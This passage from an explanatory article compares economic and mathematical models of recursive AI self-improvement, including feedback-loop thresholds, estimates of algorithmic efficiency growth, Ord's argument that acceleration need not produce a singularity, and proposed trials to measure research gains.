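The first term shrinks the lead, because a developer who is ahead faces harder problems sooner. The second term enlarges it, because better AI helps later research. When g = s, the two terms cancel if the lead is constant, so the threshold is at R = 1 for any v and τ. In this simple model, hiring more researchers speeds up progress but does not change R.

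The speed of progress and the delay do affect how fast a lead grows once R is above one. Substituting u = exp(qt) gives

q + vs = vg·exp(−qτ).

As v increases, the growth rate q approaches ln(R)/τ but cannot exceed it. The table lists solutions to this equation for R = 1.2 and a half-year delay. The baseline uses the initial speed and hardening from Burtsev's simulations.

| Speed of progress | Time for a lead to double |
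|---|---|
| Baseline | 44 years |
| 10 times baseline | 6.2 years |
| 100 times baseline | 2.3 years |
| Unlimited | 1.9 years |

A loop can therefore be above its critical point for years before anyone notices. The 1.9-year figure is a limit for the fastest possible research, not a forecast for R = 1.2.

R can also fall again. In Burtsev's simulations, hardening increases without limit as AI approaches the best that current methods allow, so every period of self-amplification eventually ends. A new method could raise the maximum that AI can reach and start another period.

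In the simulations, feedback also speeds up AI progress when it is too weak for R ever to exceed one. Without feedback, AI reaches an illustrative threshold for AGI after 24 years and one for superintelligence after 96. With the weak feedback, these times fall to 21 and 74 years, and with the strongest feedback simulated, they fall to 4.5 and 5 years. Burtsev assumed the gain and the hardening instead of measuring them, so these times are useful for comparing mechanisms but are not forecasts.

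### Productivity per point of capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold in quantities that researchers can partly measure. Algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half the compute. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in A increases its rate of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1%, the growth rate (dA/dt)/A rises. The threshold is therefore the point where the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A equals one, with staff and hardware held fixed.

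The total adds up two routes. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Assuming that the direct route is below one on its own, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as

(return to research) × (research gain per capability point) × (capability points per unit of ln A) > 1.

They measure capability by the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and research inputs each roughly triple every year, which gives a return of one. From Epoch's data, they estimate that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 index points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by e does too. For the feedback loop to be above its critical point, the research gain per index point must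 therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from a time when studies had found no conclusive gain. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain. They also think fourfold is very likely too high, and AI's effect on human tasks overstates its effect on research that also needs experiments.

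However, the estimate of efficiency growth can change whether the loop appears to be above its critical point. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of pretraining triples each year, while Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold each year. Hans Gundlach and others estimated annual growth of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scales. The table recalculates the product for these three rates, with research inputs still tripling each year. It also includes a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

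| Yearly growth in efficiency | Loop strength with a twofold gain | Loop strength with a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3x | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10x | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds one, so the loop was more likely below its threshold than above it over this period. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would have been 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

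Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR. They think the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress.

Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms while improving more slowly at work whose quality is hard to check.

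### Loops between laboratories and industries

Measuring one laboratory may miss part of the loop. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads on average to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev generalises this to any number of laboratories with a matrix of such transfers. The threshold is where the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is the long-run growth factor in improvements per generation, equals one.

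The same mathematics applies to industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one raises research productivity in others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

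In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A singularity means that modelled output becomes infinite at a finite date. The result is a good reason not to study software alone, but the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated. Feedback loops through hardware are also slow, since better chips require new designs and often new factories.

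### Acceleration without a singularity

A loop above its threshold does not have to produce a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts with the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where A is now any measure of AI's ability. Each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time to go from A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Suppose A starts at A₀ > 0 and grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A). If f stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity is finite, A has a singularity, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time equal to that integral. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and A grows exponentially.

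Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log A. A's proportional growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. The elasticity of A log A is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above one. The function therefore meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration at every level of A but never produces a singularity.

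Whether a feedback loop can produce a singularity depends more on its generation time, here the time for one trip round the loop, than on the size of each gain. If every trip takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains become. A singularity requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

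Ord describes an example by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take about 46 months, and then speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. That is still fast, but it is not a singularity, because speed stays finite.

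Ord expects progress to accelerate until generation times stop falling, continue exponentially for a while, and then level off. The argument is convincing against models that treat every acceleration as a singularity, because training and testing an AI model take time. It is less reassuring about safety, as Ord acknowledges, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year.

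### A newer estimate with two thresholds

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a loop in the conventional model can explode once AI does all the research if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the two rates are equal, which puts the model exactly at its threshold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. Its model separates efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on automated tasks, from capability, the share of tasks AI can do. Tasks complement one another, so many copies of a weak model cannot replace a person on a task it cannot do. At the paper's degree of complementarity, unlimited AI labour raises total research output at most about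 sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%.

The feedback loop is therefore above its critical point only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by the remaining human tasks, so the smaller of the two returns determines the outcome.

| Return | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
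| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both estimates are above one, but both intervals extend below it. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both returns exceeded one in 49% of draws. The share was 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli's 49% concerns whether the loop would eventually sustain itself as automation continues, so it is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is below its threshold at today's level of automation. It is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. The model also holds the total amount of hardware fixed, which ignores economic loops that would make an explosion more likely. Its capability estimate relies on METR's time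 horizons and an assumed distribution of task lengths.

The models differ in what has to cross the threshold and in what they take for granted.

| Model | Condition | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev | Realised gain exceeds hardening | Invented values for both |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Total elasticity exceeds one | Past returns to research still apply |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Combined loops outweigh diminishing returns | Software research is fully automated |
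| Ord | Infinitely many trips round the loop fit into a finite time, with unlimited total gains | No specific values |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability returns both exceed one | Returns stay constant as AI improves |

### What researchers have measured

The inputs to these models vary greatly in quality. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the published estimates.

| Quantity | Estimate | Who produced it |
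|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 10x a year | Ho, Gundlach and others |
| Growth in staff at leading developers | 2x to 3x a year | Epoch AI |
| Growth in the total stock of AI chips | 3.3x a year | Epoch AI |
| Capability gained from ten times the compute | About 15 index points | Cunningham and colleagues, from Epoch AI's data |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4x to 2x, and about 4x | Self-reports to METR and to Anthropic |
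| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | None | Nobody |
| Realised gain and hardening, as Burtsev defines them | None | Nobody |

OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but this does not show how large the share is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Burtsev's half-year delay is also an assumption. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times.

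Rapid progress can come from inputs outside the loop, so it isn't sufficient evidence of a reproduction number above one. If staff and compute triple every year and the return to research is one, efficiency triples every year even if AI contributes nothing. Similarly, a stronger neutron source makes a subcritical pile more active without changing k. The acceleration in capability scores during 2024 is also weak evidence, because developers changed their training methods that year.

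A loop can also be above its critical point while progress is slow. With R at 1.2 and research at Burtsev's baseline speed, a lead takes 44 years to double, which is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress on any benchmark. Ord adds that even an accurate measurement of the loop today can't show whether there will be a singularity, because the integral depends on f(A) at every future level of A. An elasticity above one is still some evidence of an explosion, but it is little help in predicting how long the acceleration will last.

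A developer could measure how much a newer model helps researchers improve training by running the kind of randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues recommend. It would give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, keep their compute equal, and compare how much they improve the training of a test model. If the standard deviation of researchers' results is 50% of the average, the trial would need about 1,100 researchers per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a gain of 15% from one of 9% at the 5% significance level. Comparing models four index points apart instead of one would reduce this to about 70 per group. The developer would have to repeat the trial with later models, because the gain per point may be rising.
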